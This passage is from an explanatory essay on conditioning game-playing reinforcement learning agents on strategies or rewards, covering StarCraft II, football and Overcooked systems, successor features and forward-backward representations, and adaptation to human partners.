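Each type of reward was active only 25 percent of the time. The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, regardless of the chosen strategy. A penalty discouraged the network from moving away from the policy it had learned by imitation. That policy also took the strategy as an input, so the pull towards human play could differ between strategies. The network's opponents were current and earlier versions of itself and agents trained to find weaknesses.

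Two games with the same opening and the same record of what appeared earn the same extra rewards, even if the army attacks after five minutes in one and stays at home in the other. The record shows only whether a type of unit was present, so on this description one flying unit and forty would count the same. When to attack, how to divide the army and what to do when a fight goes badly depend on what wins and on how people played such strategies.

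None of this is a defect in AlphaStar, because its strategy input had a different purpose. Vinyals and colleagues used human openings to keep training from narrowing to a few strategies. In a simplified comparison on one map, adding the input raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,400 to 1,540. The program played people online without a requested strategy, so its Grandmaster rating doesn't measure how well it carries out a strategy that someone else picks.

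A later reimplementation comes closer to testing that. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built at Tencent with much less computing power, which plays only the Zerg, one of the game's three races. Its strategy input also includes the coordinates of the first 20 buildings and units. But the rewards listed in the paper compare only the order of construction and what the player made, so none is for building in the requested place. The network may still have learned to use the coordinates while imitating people, since a human player's buildings stood where the input put them. Training can therefore tie behaviour to a strategy input through data as well as through reward.

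Han and colleagues invited four strong human players, two of them Grandmasters, to play against the program. It played half the games without a requested strategy and half with one drawn at random from 25 openings, and it won 35 of 36. The Grandmasters praised its varied strategies and its handling of the economy, but one of them found it poor at multitasking, or managing several actions around the map at once. Requesting a different opening might change this indirectly, but the strategy input has no entry for requesting better multitasking.

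### Following the request more closely and losing more games

Justesen and colleagues trained a StarCraft II network whose adherence to a given strategy can be compared directly with its results. The network is conditioned on a mix of 15 types of army unit, and scripts control the fighting. They tested four settings, each at the centre of a cluster of similar human games. For comparison, they also trained a separate network on each cluster alone, using between 74 and 189 replays instead of 7,777.

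Every network played 100 games against an easy built-in opponent. The distance in the table is how far the army mix the network produced was from the requested mix, so a lower number means the network followed the request more closely.

| Army typical of the request | Separate network: distance | Separate network: wins | Shared network: distance | Shared network: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellions and Cyclones (vehicles) | 0.05 | 3 | 0.21 | 27 |
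| Marines only (infantry) | 0.00 | 7 | 0.05 | 76 |
| Many Marines with Siege Tanks | 0.31 | 18 | 0.29 | 47 |
| Mixed, with fewer Marines | 0.04 | 0 | 0.36 | 16 |

The separate networks followed three of the four requests more closely but lost far more games under all four. The clearest case is the request for only Marines. The separate network matched it almost exactly and won 7 games, while the shared network was slightly further off and won 76. On average, the separate network built 19 Marines a game and the shared network built 81. The request sets only the army's proportions, so an army of 19 Marines fits it as well as an army of 81.

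Justesen and colleagues think the separate networks had too few examples to cope with situations outside their cluster. Losing may also partly explain the small armies, since a player who loses early has less time to build. In either case, the distance score does not show the problem. Someone choosing between the two networks by adherence would have picked the worse one for three of the four requests.

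The shared network responds to its condition. For each setting, the army it produced was closer to the requested cluster than to the other three, although only barely for Marines with Siege Tanks. An ordinary imitation network without a condition won 41 games, so the choice of setting could make the result much better or much worse. When an automatic search chose the setting between games, it mostly chose Marines and won 61 games out of 100.

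These win rates are not a general ranking of the four strategies, because the same scripts commanded the army throughout. A person could not use the condition to ask for a different way of fighting. Marines may have done well because they suited simple scripts and a weak opponent. Justesen and colleagues point out that adapting the setting means adapting to the bot's peculiarities as well as to the opponent. With better control of the army, the strategies might rank differently, even if the network responded to each setting as before.

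The strategy label also did little to help predict individual decisions. The shared network predicted a human player's next build action correctly 48.2 percent of the time, against 48.1 percent for the ordinary imitation network. Part of the reason may be that the state lists what the player has already built, which reveals much of the strategy. But even with the label, the network often couldn't predict which of the plausible next steps a particular player would take.

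### Why adherence scores miss bad execution

Designers usually measure adherence with nearly the same quantity that they rewarded. The Sony project is typical:

| Requested style | What the style reward paid for | What the style score measured |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Damage with that weapon | Share of all damage done with that weapon |
| An element | Damage during the requested state, choosing the right ammunition and building up the state | Share of all damage done during that state |
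| Traps | Damage from traps, keeping clear of them and luring the enemy in | Share of all damage done by traps |
| Machine parts | Damage to the parts and removing them | Share of the parts removed |

A high score on such a measure shows that training achieved what it targeted, but if the target was wrong, the measure is wrong in the same way. An agent would get a perfect score of 1 whether it blew up every canister or detached them all neatly. The trap score also leaves out some of what the designers chose to reward, since an agent could stand too close to its own traps and still do all its damage with them.

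Adherence scores are still useful for finding failures to respond. From a score of 0.41 for shock, designers can see that most of the damage happened outside the requested state. To find bad execution, they need to measure something the reward left out, such as whether a removed part is intact or how often a deep-defending team fouls. They must either think of that measure beforehand or have people watch the agent. The Grandmaster who complained about multitasking found a weakness in TStarBot-X that was not apparent from its 35 wins in 36 games.

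The win rate is a partial check because it can reveal when an agent follows a style at the expense of the task, as it did in the StarCraft II comparison. But the task reward also encourages winning, and the win rate misses the same things the reward does. For example, a team that wins by fouling scores well on both adherence and win rate.

### The case for leaving details open

A defender of strategy labels can object that leaving details open is the purpose of delegation. A football coach who tells the team to sit deep doesn't list every tackle and pass. The players can see things from the pitch that the coach can't, and may have skills the coach lacks, so the team would play worse if the coach dictated every movement. On this view, premise 4 describes an advantage and presents it as a lack of control.

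Several of the cases support the objection. When players ask Sony's agent for an elemental style, it may use one weapon to put the enemy into the requested state, then switch to a more powerful one while the state lasts. A request that fixed the weapon would have ruled this out. TStarBot-X adapts to its opponent when nobody requests a strategy. In sets of 100 games, it made more Overseers (flying scouts) against an opponent that used Lurkers, and large numbers of Hydralisks against one that used flying Mutalisks. An operator could not have chosen the right army in advance without knowing what the opponent would do.

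The usual reply is that human players fill the gaps with an understanding they largely share with the coach. Footballers know the rules, what the team is trying to achieve and what the coach criticised last week. If they are unsure whether "sit deep" allows tactical fouls, they can ask. A trained policy fills the same gaps with whatever behaviour training reinforced. If fouls prevented goals and went unpenalised in training, the policy fouls, and disapproval changes this only if it enters through the reward, the data or the inputs.

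TStarBot-X's responses to Lurkers and Mutalisks support the reply, because at least some of the good judgement in these delegated details came from people who knew the game. Han and colleagues note that people learn that Hydralisks are strong against Mutalisks by reading the game's instructions and checking in a few matches. The program would have needed an enormous number of games to discover such facts by trial and error. The designers therefore wrote six rules by hand and trained the network to follow them in certain critical situations. Under one rule, the agent makes Overseers after it sees a Lurker. Under another, it puts up a building that gives access to Hydralisks or Mutalisks after it sees an enemy air unit. The network performed the relevant actions more often with these rules than without them.

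AlphaStar weakens the contrast with human players. It learned to imitate nearly a million human games and was penalised for departing from what it had learned, so it kept habits that nobody had to write down. The network trained by imitation alone ranked above 84 percent of human players. Demonstrations can therefore supply part of the understanding that a coach and a player share, but only to the extent that the people in the recordings did what the operator would want, since the network would also foul if most of them did.

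Human delegation has failures of the same kind. A striker with a bonus for every goal may shoot when a pass would be better, and a new player may misread an instruction that the rest of the team understands. None of these experiments compared how a person and a network carried out the same label, so they cannot show how large the difference is. The exploded parts are the strongest support for the reply, because the designers judged the method crude and could trace it to a distinction missing from their reward. The gap did no harm in the cases of the drifting car and the choice of weapons for frost.

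Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how well the rewards, data and rules used in training covered what the operator would want. When a detail matters enough, designers can also enforce it outside the network. To make AlphaStar play at a human pace, Vinyals and colleagues put a separate layer between the network and the game that allowed at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. This limit was fully specified, because the program enforced it under every strategy, whatever the network had learned.

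## Whether more controls, or controls indexed by reward, close the gap

A defender of conditioned policies can reply that designers can add more conditions. Three labels may be too few for a football manager, but designers could add thirty more, or let the manager describe what they want instead. In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, an input with 1,048,576 labels, one per policy, would let the operator pick any deterministic behaviour. On this view, selecting becomes specifying once the interface is large enough. Designers have tried to enlarge it by adding parameters and by letting the operator supply a reward function at run time.

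### Combinations grow faster than practice

Sony's combat agent has 18 style weights. If each could only be on or off, there would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, and a nineteenth style would double that number. Only one style is active in 87 percent of training battles, so each style is active alone in about 4.8 percent of all battles. If the program spread those same single-style battles over all 153 pairs of styles, each pair would be used in less than 0.6 percent of all battles.

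Many combinations also contain incompatible requests. The player's character can fire only one weapon at a time, so a request for two weapons at full strength has no obvious correct response. According to Capobianco and colleagues, the agent then favours whichever style earns more reward.

They tested training on the combinations by drawing all 18 weights independently. With the ranges they used, a typical draw combines about 17 styles. Performance against the two hardest enemies dropped significantly. As they acknowledge, the test favoured the original method because it used only one style at a time. A network trained on mixtures might have been better at mixtures, but this experiment did not measure that.

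They also tried training with one style active at a time, always at the strength used in the test. To their surprise, this did worse than varying the strength. It seems to help to practise neighbouring strengths of one style, but not a jumble of styles. In the racing game, they drew the style settings independently. That game had only five styles, and a car can save fuel and defend its position at the same time.

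Tencent's football system has ten kinds of behaviour to control, whereas methods for learning several objectives typically support two to four, according to *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*. Sun and colleagues therefore gave some settings more practice than others. The probability of drawing a value zᵢ for a parameter is

P(zᵢ) ∝ exp(H_max − H(zᵢ))

where H(zᵢ) is the entropy, or average randomness, of the policy's actions under that value, and H_max is the highest entropy for any value of the parameter. A value with an entropy one unit lower than another's gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much practice.

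With otherwise identical training, this prioritised sampling raised style-based expected utility, the average return over style settings, from 1.81 under uniform sampling to 3.50. It also raised the Elo rating from 1,029 to 1,142, which corresponds to an expected score of about 66 percent against the version trained with uniform sampling, counting a draw as half a win.

The gain is large, but the designers wrote the rewards used to measure it. Prioritising also gives the policy less practice with settings under which it still acts randomly. Sun and colleagues suspect such settings may never produce an effective style, but an operator can still request them.

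### Controls that interfere with each other

Changing one parameter can also affect behaviours that other parameters control. In an appendix to *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, Sun and colleagues report setting one parameter at a time to 0 or 1, keeping the others at a baseline, and playing 1,000 matches for each setting.

| Parameter | Value | Win rate | Goals conceded per match | Passes per match |
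|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 133 |
| Win | 1 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 138 |
| Goal | 0 | 0.34 | 2.52 | 137 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 123 |
| Pass | 0 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 131 |
| Pass | 1 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 150 |
| Spacing | 0 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 163 |
| Spacing | 1 | 0.33 | 3.89 | 118 |

A control's name can be a poor guide to its effect. Raising Pass from 0 to 1 adds 19 passes a match, but moving the players closer together adds 45, because short passes are easier. Raising Win adds 4 percentage points to the win rate, while raising Goal adds 25, so a manager who wants to win would do better to raise Goal.

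These measurements come from varying one parameter around a single baseline. Pass may have a different effect when the players are already close together, and with ten parameters there are far too many baselines to test. Each new control therefore gives the operator something else to adjust and makes the effects of the existing controls harder to predict.

### The price of following a style

A continuous weight lets the operator choose how much success to give up for a style. Capobianco and colleagues measured this tradeoff by stepping through the range of weights for six styles. For melee, or fighting with the spear, the agent's win rate fell from nearly 100 percent to 40 percent as it followed the style more strictly. The 40 percent figure is hard to reconcile with their main evaluation, where the agent won 83 percent of its battles with the melee weight at about 95 percent of its maximum.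 They do not explain the difference, although tougher enemies could account for it.

Such a curve could reflect a limit of the task, since a spear is a poor weapon against a giant machine, or the difficulty of training one network on 18 styles. The specialist agents help separate these explanations. A network trained only on melee dealt 92 percent of its damage with melee and won 86 percent of its battles, compared with 90 and 83 percent for the general agent. The specialists for traps and for one of the weapons also won just 3 percentage points more often than the general agent, and those for shock and canisters won far less often. Sharing a network therefore does little harm in these cases, and the task probably accounts for most of the performance lost by fighting in melee.

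A new style need not make the old ones worse, which helps anyone who wants to add controls. But the operator can still only choose points on the curve. A player who wants the agent to use its spear against weak machines and a bow against strong ones has to change the setting before each fight, unless designers train a style for that rule.

### Where the specifying happens

Adding a parameter requires a reward that gives it meaning. According to the appendix to Capobianco and colleagues' paper, rewarding the humanoid for matching a requested step length was not enough, because it could collect the reward with "vibrating" steps. The designers therefore limited each foot's share of a stride. They also limited how far the knees could bend, penalised the humanoid for taking too long to change feet, and added information such as which foot should land next.

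Designers also have to decide how strong each style may become. The maximum weight is 0.3 for the Skykiller and 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster. Even without a request, the agent deals most of its damage with the Skykiller and hardly ever uses the Boltblaster, so it probably needs a much larger incentive to use the Boltblaster.

A parameter can come close to specifying one feature once the designers have defined that feature and made it adjustable. An operator can request a measurable step length, such as 0.5 metres, and the trained humanoid stays within a small margin of it in about 95 percent of cases. But the operator supplies only the number. The designers decided beforehand what counted as a proper step, and no setting lets the operator request a limp.

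A language interface can make the set of controls look larger than it is. The football system's Style Interpreter accepts any sentence but outputs a fixed list of style parameters. "Attack down the left, because their left-back is limping" can change Goal or Formation, but no parameter represents the left side of the pitch, so that part of the request cannot reach the policy.

Better translation would not help with this, because even an interpreter with zero error would lose the reference to the left-back. The interpreter's mean absolute error of 0.671 is too large to be an average per parameter. If it is a sum over ten parameters, each is off by about 0.07 on average, but Sun and colleagues don't say how they calculated it. Replacing the small language model with one six times as large reduced the error to 0.629 and made translation about eight times slower. With either model, the error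 measures agreement with parameter values that another language model proposed.

The held-out sentences also described the same six tactics as the training sentences, so the error shows how well the interpreter handles new wordings, not whether it could find good settings for a seventh tactic.

Adding parameters lets an operator obtain more of the behaviours they are likely to want. However, it lets them specify behaviour, rather than select it, only for the features that designers anticipated, and the designers do most of that specifying during training.

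### Predicting what each policy will bring

Letting the operator supply the reward avoids the need for designers to anticipate each wish. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed an influential way to do this at DeepMind. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φᵢ measures something about a step, such as whether the agent picked up an apple, and w is the list of weights. The formula looks like Sony's for style rewards, but the agent uses it differently.

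1. The agent learns a library of policies, each for a different list of weights.
2. For each policy π, it also learns the successor features ψ^π(s,a), which are the expected discounted totals of all the features if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows π.
3. The operator supplies new weights w. The value of each policy under the new reward is the weighted sum of its successor features, Q = ψ^π(s,a) · w, so the agent doesn't have to try the task to calculate it.
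4. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any policy in the library. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement.

Suppose a corridor has an apple one step to the left of the start and a pear three steps to the right, with γ = 0.9. The library contains one policy that fetches the apple and stops, and another that fetches the pear and stops. The operator gives both fruits a weight of 1. At the start, fetching the apple is worth 1 and fetching the pear is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent steps left. The apple is then gone, so the apple policy is worth 0, while the pear is four steps away and worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The agent therefore turns round and fetches the pear. Its total return is 1 + 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 1.66, although neither policy earns more than 1 on its own.

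If the operator changes the pear's weight to −1, the agent fetches the apple and stays where it is, though it has never trained on either combination. It also calculates, at run time, each option's expected score on the operator's stated reward. The Sony agent can't do this because a label such as *sit deep* doesn't specify a reward to score options against.

Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, apart from a term for errors in the predictions. They also limited how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If φ_max is the largest size of the feature list, w_j are the weights of the library's policies and ε is the largest prediction error, the loss is at most

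2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

The worst-case loss depends on the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights in the library. Suppose that γ = 0.9, the predictions are exact, and φ_max and the length of every weight vector are 1. Returns then lie between −10 and 10. If the nearest weights are 0.1 away, the loss is at most 2, or a tenth of that range. Guaranteeing this for every request would require a library of at least 400 policies for three features and more than 7 billion for ten. The combined policy can do far better than this worst case, as it does in the corridor.

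In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and collected objects of three classes, whose rewards changed 250 times. With successor features, its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 target positions, and its performance also improved on 8 other targets for which it had no dedicated policy. The features in this experiment were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already specified which positions might matter.

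The method's main limit is that the operator can choose any weights, but only for the features available. If no feature records mud, the operator cannot use the weights to tell the agent to avoid it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee is possible even when the features cannot express the reward exactly, but the agent still cannot respond to something it has no way to represent.

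Adding a feature for mud may not be enough either. Each prediction assumes that after the next step the agent returns to one of its old policies. If all of these walk through the mud, the agent may stay put even though there is a way round. The method combines policies more intelligently than a blend of labels does, but the behaviours it can produce still depend on the library. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) writes the combined policy as a function of the state and the weights *w*, so it is a policy conditioned on *w*.

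### Turning any reward into a condition

With forward-backward representations, designers do not have to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier introduced these representations in 2021, and *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the mathematics. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the goal of zero-shot reinforcement learning as an agent that acts optimally on any reward it receives at test time, without further training or planning.

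The method represents future behaviour with two learned functions, F and B, each of which returns a list of *d* numbers.

1. For each condition z, let m_z(s,a,s⁺) be the discounted number of future visits to state s⁺ after action *a* in state *s*, relative to how common s⁺ is in the training data. The network learns to approximate this as F(s,a,z) · B(s⁺).
2. The policy for z learns to choose the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z.
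3. At run time, the operator supplies a reward r(s). The program takes states from the training data, multiplies B(s) by r(s) for each, and averages the results to get a condition z_r.
4. The program gives z_r to the policy, which acts on it immediately.

The first two steps use no task reward. To see why the method works, suppose the approximation in step 1 is exact. The expected return of an action under reward r is the average of m_z(s,a,s⁺)r(s⁺) over the data, which equals F(s,a,z) · z_r. When z = z_r, step 2 has trained the policy to choose the action that maximises this quantity. No change of action in any state would then improve the policy, which in ordinary reinforcement learning means the policy is optimal.

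According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Touati and Ollivier proved that this gives the optimal values for any bounded reward function. This guarantee is far stronger than the one for successor features. In the three-place world from the section on learned repertoires, three numbers are enough, because B can give each place its own entry. A reward of 1 in the middle then makes the agent stay there, a behaviour that unsupervised skill discovery could not teach with any number of labels.

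In the larger world with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward on actions requires at most 40 numbers, one for each state-action pair. Every deterministic policy is the only best one under some reward, so a perfectly trained network could produce all 1,048,576 of them. When a reward can express what the operator wants, selecting a condition would then achieve everything that specifying a reward and training a new policy could. Premise 1 would still be true, since the network is fixed, but it would no longer limit the operator.

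### What a limited network loses

A football simulator has far too many states to list a number for each one, so real systems need a much smaller *d*. Some different rewards must then share a condition, and the agent behaves identically for those rewards.

Suppose the three-place world has to manage with *d* = 1, and training has given B the values −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The data contain each place equally often. A reward of 1 on the left gives z = −1/3, and a reward of 1 on the right gives z = 1/3, so the agent can distinguish these. But a reward of 1 in the middle gives z = 0, and so does a reward of 1 on both sides:

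(−1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1)/3 = 0

One request is for the agent to stay in the middle, and the other is for it to leave. The same behaviour cannot satisfy both, and the operator gets no warning that the two are being treated as the same request.

Some of this loss is harmless. Adding the same amount to the reward everywhere doesn't change which policy is best, so an agent doesn't need to distinguish rewards that differ only by a constant. Training also favours keeping distinctions that help predict where the agent will go. But it may lose the difference between a detached machine part and a destroyed one, because that difference may have little effect on the rest of the fight.

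The calculation of z_r can lose information too. Suppose the operator rewards an event that occurs in one of every 10,000 recorded states, and the program uses a random sample of 1,000 states. There is about a 90 percent chance that the sample contains no example of the event, in which case z = 0, the same as for no reward at all. An operator who knows about this problem can add examples of the event to the sample, if the data contain any.

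The data also limit what the policy can learn. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that agents trained on a fixed set of recordings can make wrong predictions about actions outside those recordings. If no recording shows an attack down the left, the network has to extrapolate to predict how one would go. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that forward-backward methods depend on good exploration, although it reports that they outperform methods based on successor features in a wider range of settings. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) describes an agent that collects data where its predictions are uncertain, and reports that this takes less experience than other ways of exploring.

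Even the ideal version handles only objectives that a reward can express. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) studies a broader class of objectives, which can depend on the occupancy distribution in other ways. Some of these objectives require the agent to act randomly. Standard forward-backward representations may fail to find the best policy in a small example where that policy chooses between options with equal probability.

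Researchers call large networks trained in this way behavioural foundation models. Tirinzoni and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated humanoid in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, using recordings of human movement to guide training towards humanlike behaviour. The recordings help because most of the things a humanoid body can do are useless. But by choosing the recordings, designers again influence which behaviours the network learns well.

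### Selecting by reward

In principle, a reward-indexed condition could meet the request that no menu so far has met, which is to switch the attack between wings every five minutes. The observations in Tencent's football system include the time remaining and the position of the ball, so a manager could write a reward for attacking on the left during the first five minutes, on the right during the next five, and so on. With an exact forward-backward representation of the game, the team would follow this schedule even though no designer had thought of it. However, Sun and colleagues did not train their policy this way, and a real network might blur the five-minute blocks together.

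Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for reward-indexed systems than for menus of styles. A reward-indexed system can reach behaviours that nobody named in advance. The behaviours it cannot reach depend on the size of the representation, the quality of the data and how well training worked, and an operator cannot easily see any of these.

Premise 4 also weakens, because the operator can add details that a style label leaves open. "Sit deep, but never foul" becomes a reward for defensive depth with a penalty for fouls, within the limits on what a single reward can rank. If fouls increase anyway, the operator can judge the result against the written reward by adding up what the team earned and comparing it with the prediction or with another policy's score. If the team falls short, the operator can use the same reward for further training.

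*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes the standard design, in which a network chooses actions from two inputs, the state and z. This network is still a conditioned policy, and it does not check whether the reward it earns matches the reward it predicted. The operator has stated a reward that could serve as a specification, but must either trust earlier training to satisfy it or test the behaviour themselves.

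Operators would also have to write the reward, which experienced designers find difficult. Sony's designers knew the game and could watch the agent, but they still wrote a reward that led it to blow parts off machines. If a player gave a perfect reward-indexed agent the reward "one point per part removed", it would probably blow the parts off too.

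## Why a chosen strategy does not settle how a team plays

Tencent's football system controls all four outfield players at once, so a change of setting reaches the whole team. Often an operator controls only one player, and people or other programs control the rest. Suppose the agent has one partner. If *a* is the agent's action, *b* is the partner's action and μ is the partner's policy, the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

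P(s′|s,z) = Σ π(a|s,z) × μ(b|s) × T(s′|s,a,b)

T describes how the game responds to the two actions, and the sum runs over all pairs of actions. The condition *z* appears only in π. An operator could therefore know exactly what the agent will do in every state and still not know which states will come up, because that also depends on μ. Opponents add another factor like μ.

### A coordination game

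In a hypothetical example, two defenders can each *press* or *sit deep*. The team earns 3 points if both press and 2 if both sit deep. If one presses while the other sits deep, the opponents play through the gap and the team earns nothing. The operator sets one defender's strategy, and the other defender presses with some fixed probability.

| Chance that the partner presses | Average if the agent presses | Share of failures | Average if the agent sits deep | Share of failures |
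|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 80% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.2 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 40% | 0.8 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

With a partner who presses 60 percent of the time, *press* earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average and *sit deep* earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The operator should choose *press*, but the team will still fail 40 percent of the time. The agent presses every time, so its adherence is perfect whether or not the team defends well.

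The best label also depends on the opponents. Suppose they are good at hitting long passes over a press, so that pressing together earns only 1. With the same partner, *press* now averages 0.6 and *sit deep* averages 0.8, so *sit deep* becomes the better choice.

An agent that could see the partner's choice in time to match it would average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. An agent that has to guess, and is equally accurate whatever the partner does, must be right more than 69 percent of the time to beat one that always presses. An agent that could get the partner to press every time would earn 3.

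### A coach that sends strategies to the players

Designers who train all the players can prevent mismatches by having one network coordinate them. *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) describes an early system of this kind, COPA. Each player sees only part of the world, while a coach network sees all of it and periodically sends each player a strategy vector, a list of numbers on which the player's network conditions its actions. In the coordination game, the coach could send both defenders a vector for pressing.

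A coach is most useful when the team changes. Liu and colleagues mention a football team that loses a player to a red card and may need to defend more. They also describe a small puzzle in which each player has a skill level and decides whether to take on a task. The team's reward is the highest skill among those who take it on, plus 1, minus the number who do. With skills of 5 and 3, the team earns 5 if only the better player acts and 4 if both do. If a player with a skill of 7 joins, the player with a skill of 5 should no longer act, but first has to find out that the newcomer has joined.

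Training raises the team's reward and favours vectors that an observer could infer from the player's later behaviour, much as in unsupervised skill discovery. Liu and colleagues tested COPA on collecting resources, a rescue game and small StarCraft battles, including with team compositions absent from training. Performance stayed high even when the coach communicated only 13 percent of the time. In the rescue game, players who saw everything did worse than players with partial views, and teams with a coach did better than either, so giving each player more information evidently did not make up for the lack of a common plan.

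In COPA, the coach network chooses the vectors that condition the players' behaviour. A person could take over that choice only after working out what the vectors do. COPA also has no stored partner strategies to match. It can handle a new mixture of players trained to use its vectors, but a human teammate would have no use for the vectors.

### Libraries of partner strategies

An agent that plays with a stranger has to work out what the stranger is doing and adapt to it. In the video game Team Space Fortress, two players fly spaceships around a rotating fortress. The fortress opens its shield when it fires, so one player acts as bait while the other shoots through the opening. Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, built a library of 11 shooter and 13 bait policies and tested them together to find each one's best partner. In a game with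 a person, their agent finds the stored policy that most resembles the person's recent play and switches to that policy's best partner.

This agent did 42.3 percent better than one that adapted at random. Random adaptation is a weak baseline, since it can break up a good pairing, but teams with this agent also reached a stable state sooner than teams with an agent that never adapted. For human shooters, how closely the person's nearest stored type resembled the optimal type accounted for 70 percent of the variance in team performance.

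Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, blended stored policies instead of picking one. They used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare and serve soup. From recordings of human pairs in five kitchens, they grouped the pairs by how they ordered and divided the work, and trained one policy for each group. With a new partner, each stored policy predicts the partner's actions and collects a penalty dₖ for its errors, with recent errors counting for more. The agent gives each of the K policies the weight

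wₖ = (1 − dₖ/D)/(K − 1)

where D is the sum of all the penalties, and takes the action with the most weighted support.

The weights depend only on the relative sizes of the penalties. With two stored policies, penalties of 1 and 3 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Penalties of 10 and 30 give the same weights, although a partner who produces penalties that large resembles neither policy. The weights therefore don't show when a partner fits nothing in the library. Li and colleagues' agent has the same weakness, because one stored policy is always the most similar.

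In a study with 125 people, Zhao and colleagues compared their agent with one trained alongside a single model of human play. Their agent improved the team's task performance in two of the five kitchens and the smoothness of the collaboration in three, a modest gain. Both library agents choose their own condition, and the human partner can influence the choice only by playing differently.

### TALENTS and partners who change their minds

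Later work trained one network for all the partner types it might meet. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents such an agent, TALENTS:

1. A network learns to predict players' next actions from recorded games, and in doing so compresses a stretch of play into a few numbers.
2. A clustering program sorts these numbers into partner types.
3. The agent trains with simulated partners of each type. It receives the type as its condition, which makes some actions more probable and others less so.
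4. With a new partner, the agent checks which type best predicts the partner's actions and sets its own condition to match.

People often change their approach mid-game. TALENTS keeps a weight for each type and multiplies it after every action by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the type's prediction error and η is the learning rate. It then shares a small fraction α of the total weight equally among all the types, so that none drops to nearly zero. Suppose there are two types, pressing and sitting deep, and each action is four times as likely under the partner's true type as under the other. If the partner presses for 500 actions and then sits deep, an agent that doesn't share weight needs about 500 more actions to conclude that the partner has switched, while one that does, with η = 1 and α = 0.01, needs four.

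The main comparison used 12 simulated partners held out from training. The scores are for agents whose training partners each had different preferences about kitchen tasks. GAMMA, an earlier method, also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into types, and the "general" agent learned to respond to a whole population. In a test that swapped the partner halfway through, a version without sharing failed to update its estimate and earned less in the second half.

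| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The Forced Coordination kitchen divides the duties strictly between the two cooks. TALENTS probably did poorly there because many of its simulated partners were unskilled or uncooperative, so it seldom earned a reward to learn from. With 119 human participants in three of these kitchens, TALENTS achieved higher team scores than both alternatives. Participants also rated it above the general agent for fluency and trust. It had never trained on human data, so its stored types apparently covered enough of their behaviour.

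The paper claims that, when a partner uses a truly new strategy, the agent performs no worse than the best response to the closest strategy seen in training. The bound behind this claim limits errors in predicting the partner's actions but does not directly limit how badly the team can score, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a partner ignores both *press* and *sit deep* and follows one opponent around the pitch all match. *Press* might predict the partner's movements slightly better than *sit deep* does, but pressing could still be a terrible response. The paper acknowledges that TALENTS truly generalises only to partners who behave much like those in its training data.

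### A correct estimate and an unsuitable response

Even an agent that has identified its partner's strategy may fail to act on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Overcooked, using agents that plan with a large language model. The model chooses a skill, such as washing plates, and a lower-level program carries it out over many steps. If the partner starts washing plates during those steps, the agent may still continue with the same skill.

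Goel and colleagues built an agent that interrupts its current skill when the partner's actions contradict its estimate of what the partner is doing. They compared it with ProAgent, an earlier language-model planner. In the open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's skill almost equally often, 79 and 78 percent of the time. Even when its estimate was correct, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 41 percent of decisions, compared with 20 percent for the new agent. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the rates were 38 and 28 percent. In one open-kitchen test, the new agent interrupted its skills about twice per game, while replanning every ten steps earned a similar score with 43 interruptions.

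These rates come from tests with GPT-4o, which newer language models have surpassed, so they may not hold for current planners. Goel and colleagues also retested TALENTS and GAMMA, which still beat the language-model agents in most settings. Every method averaged below 100 points in Forced Coordination, while several exceeded 1,000 in the open kitchen.

### Steering the team towards a better pattern

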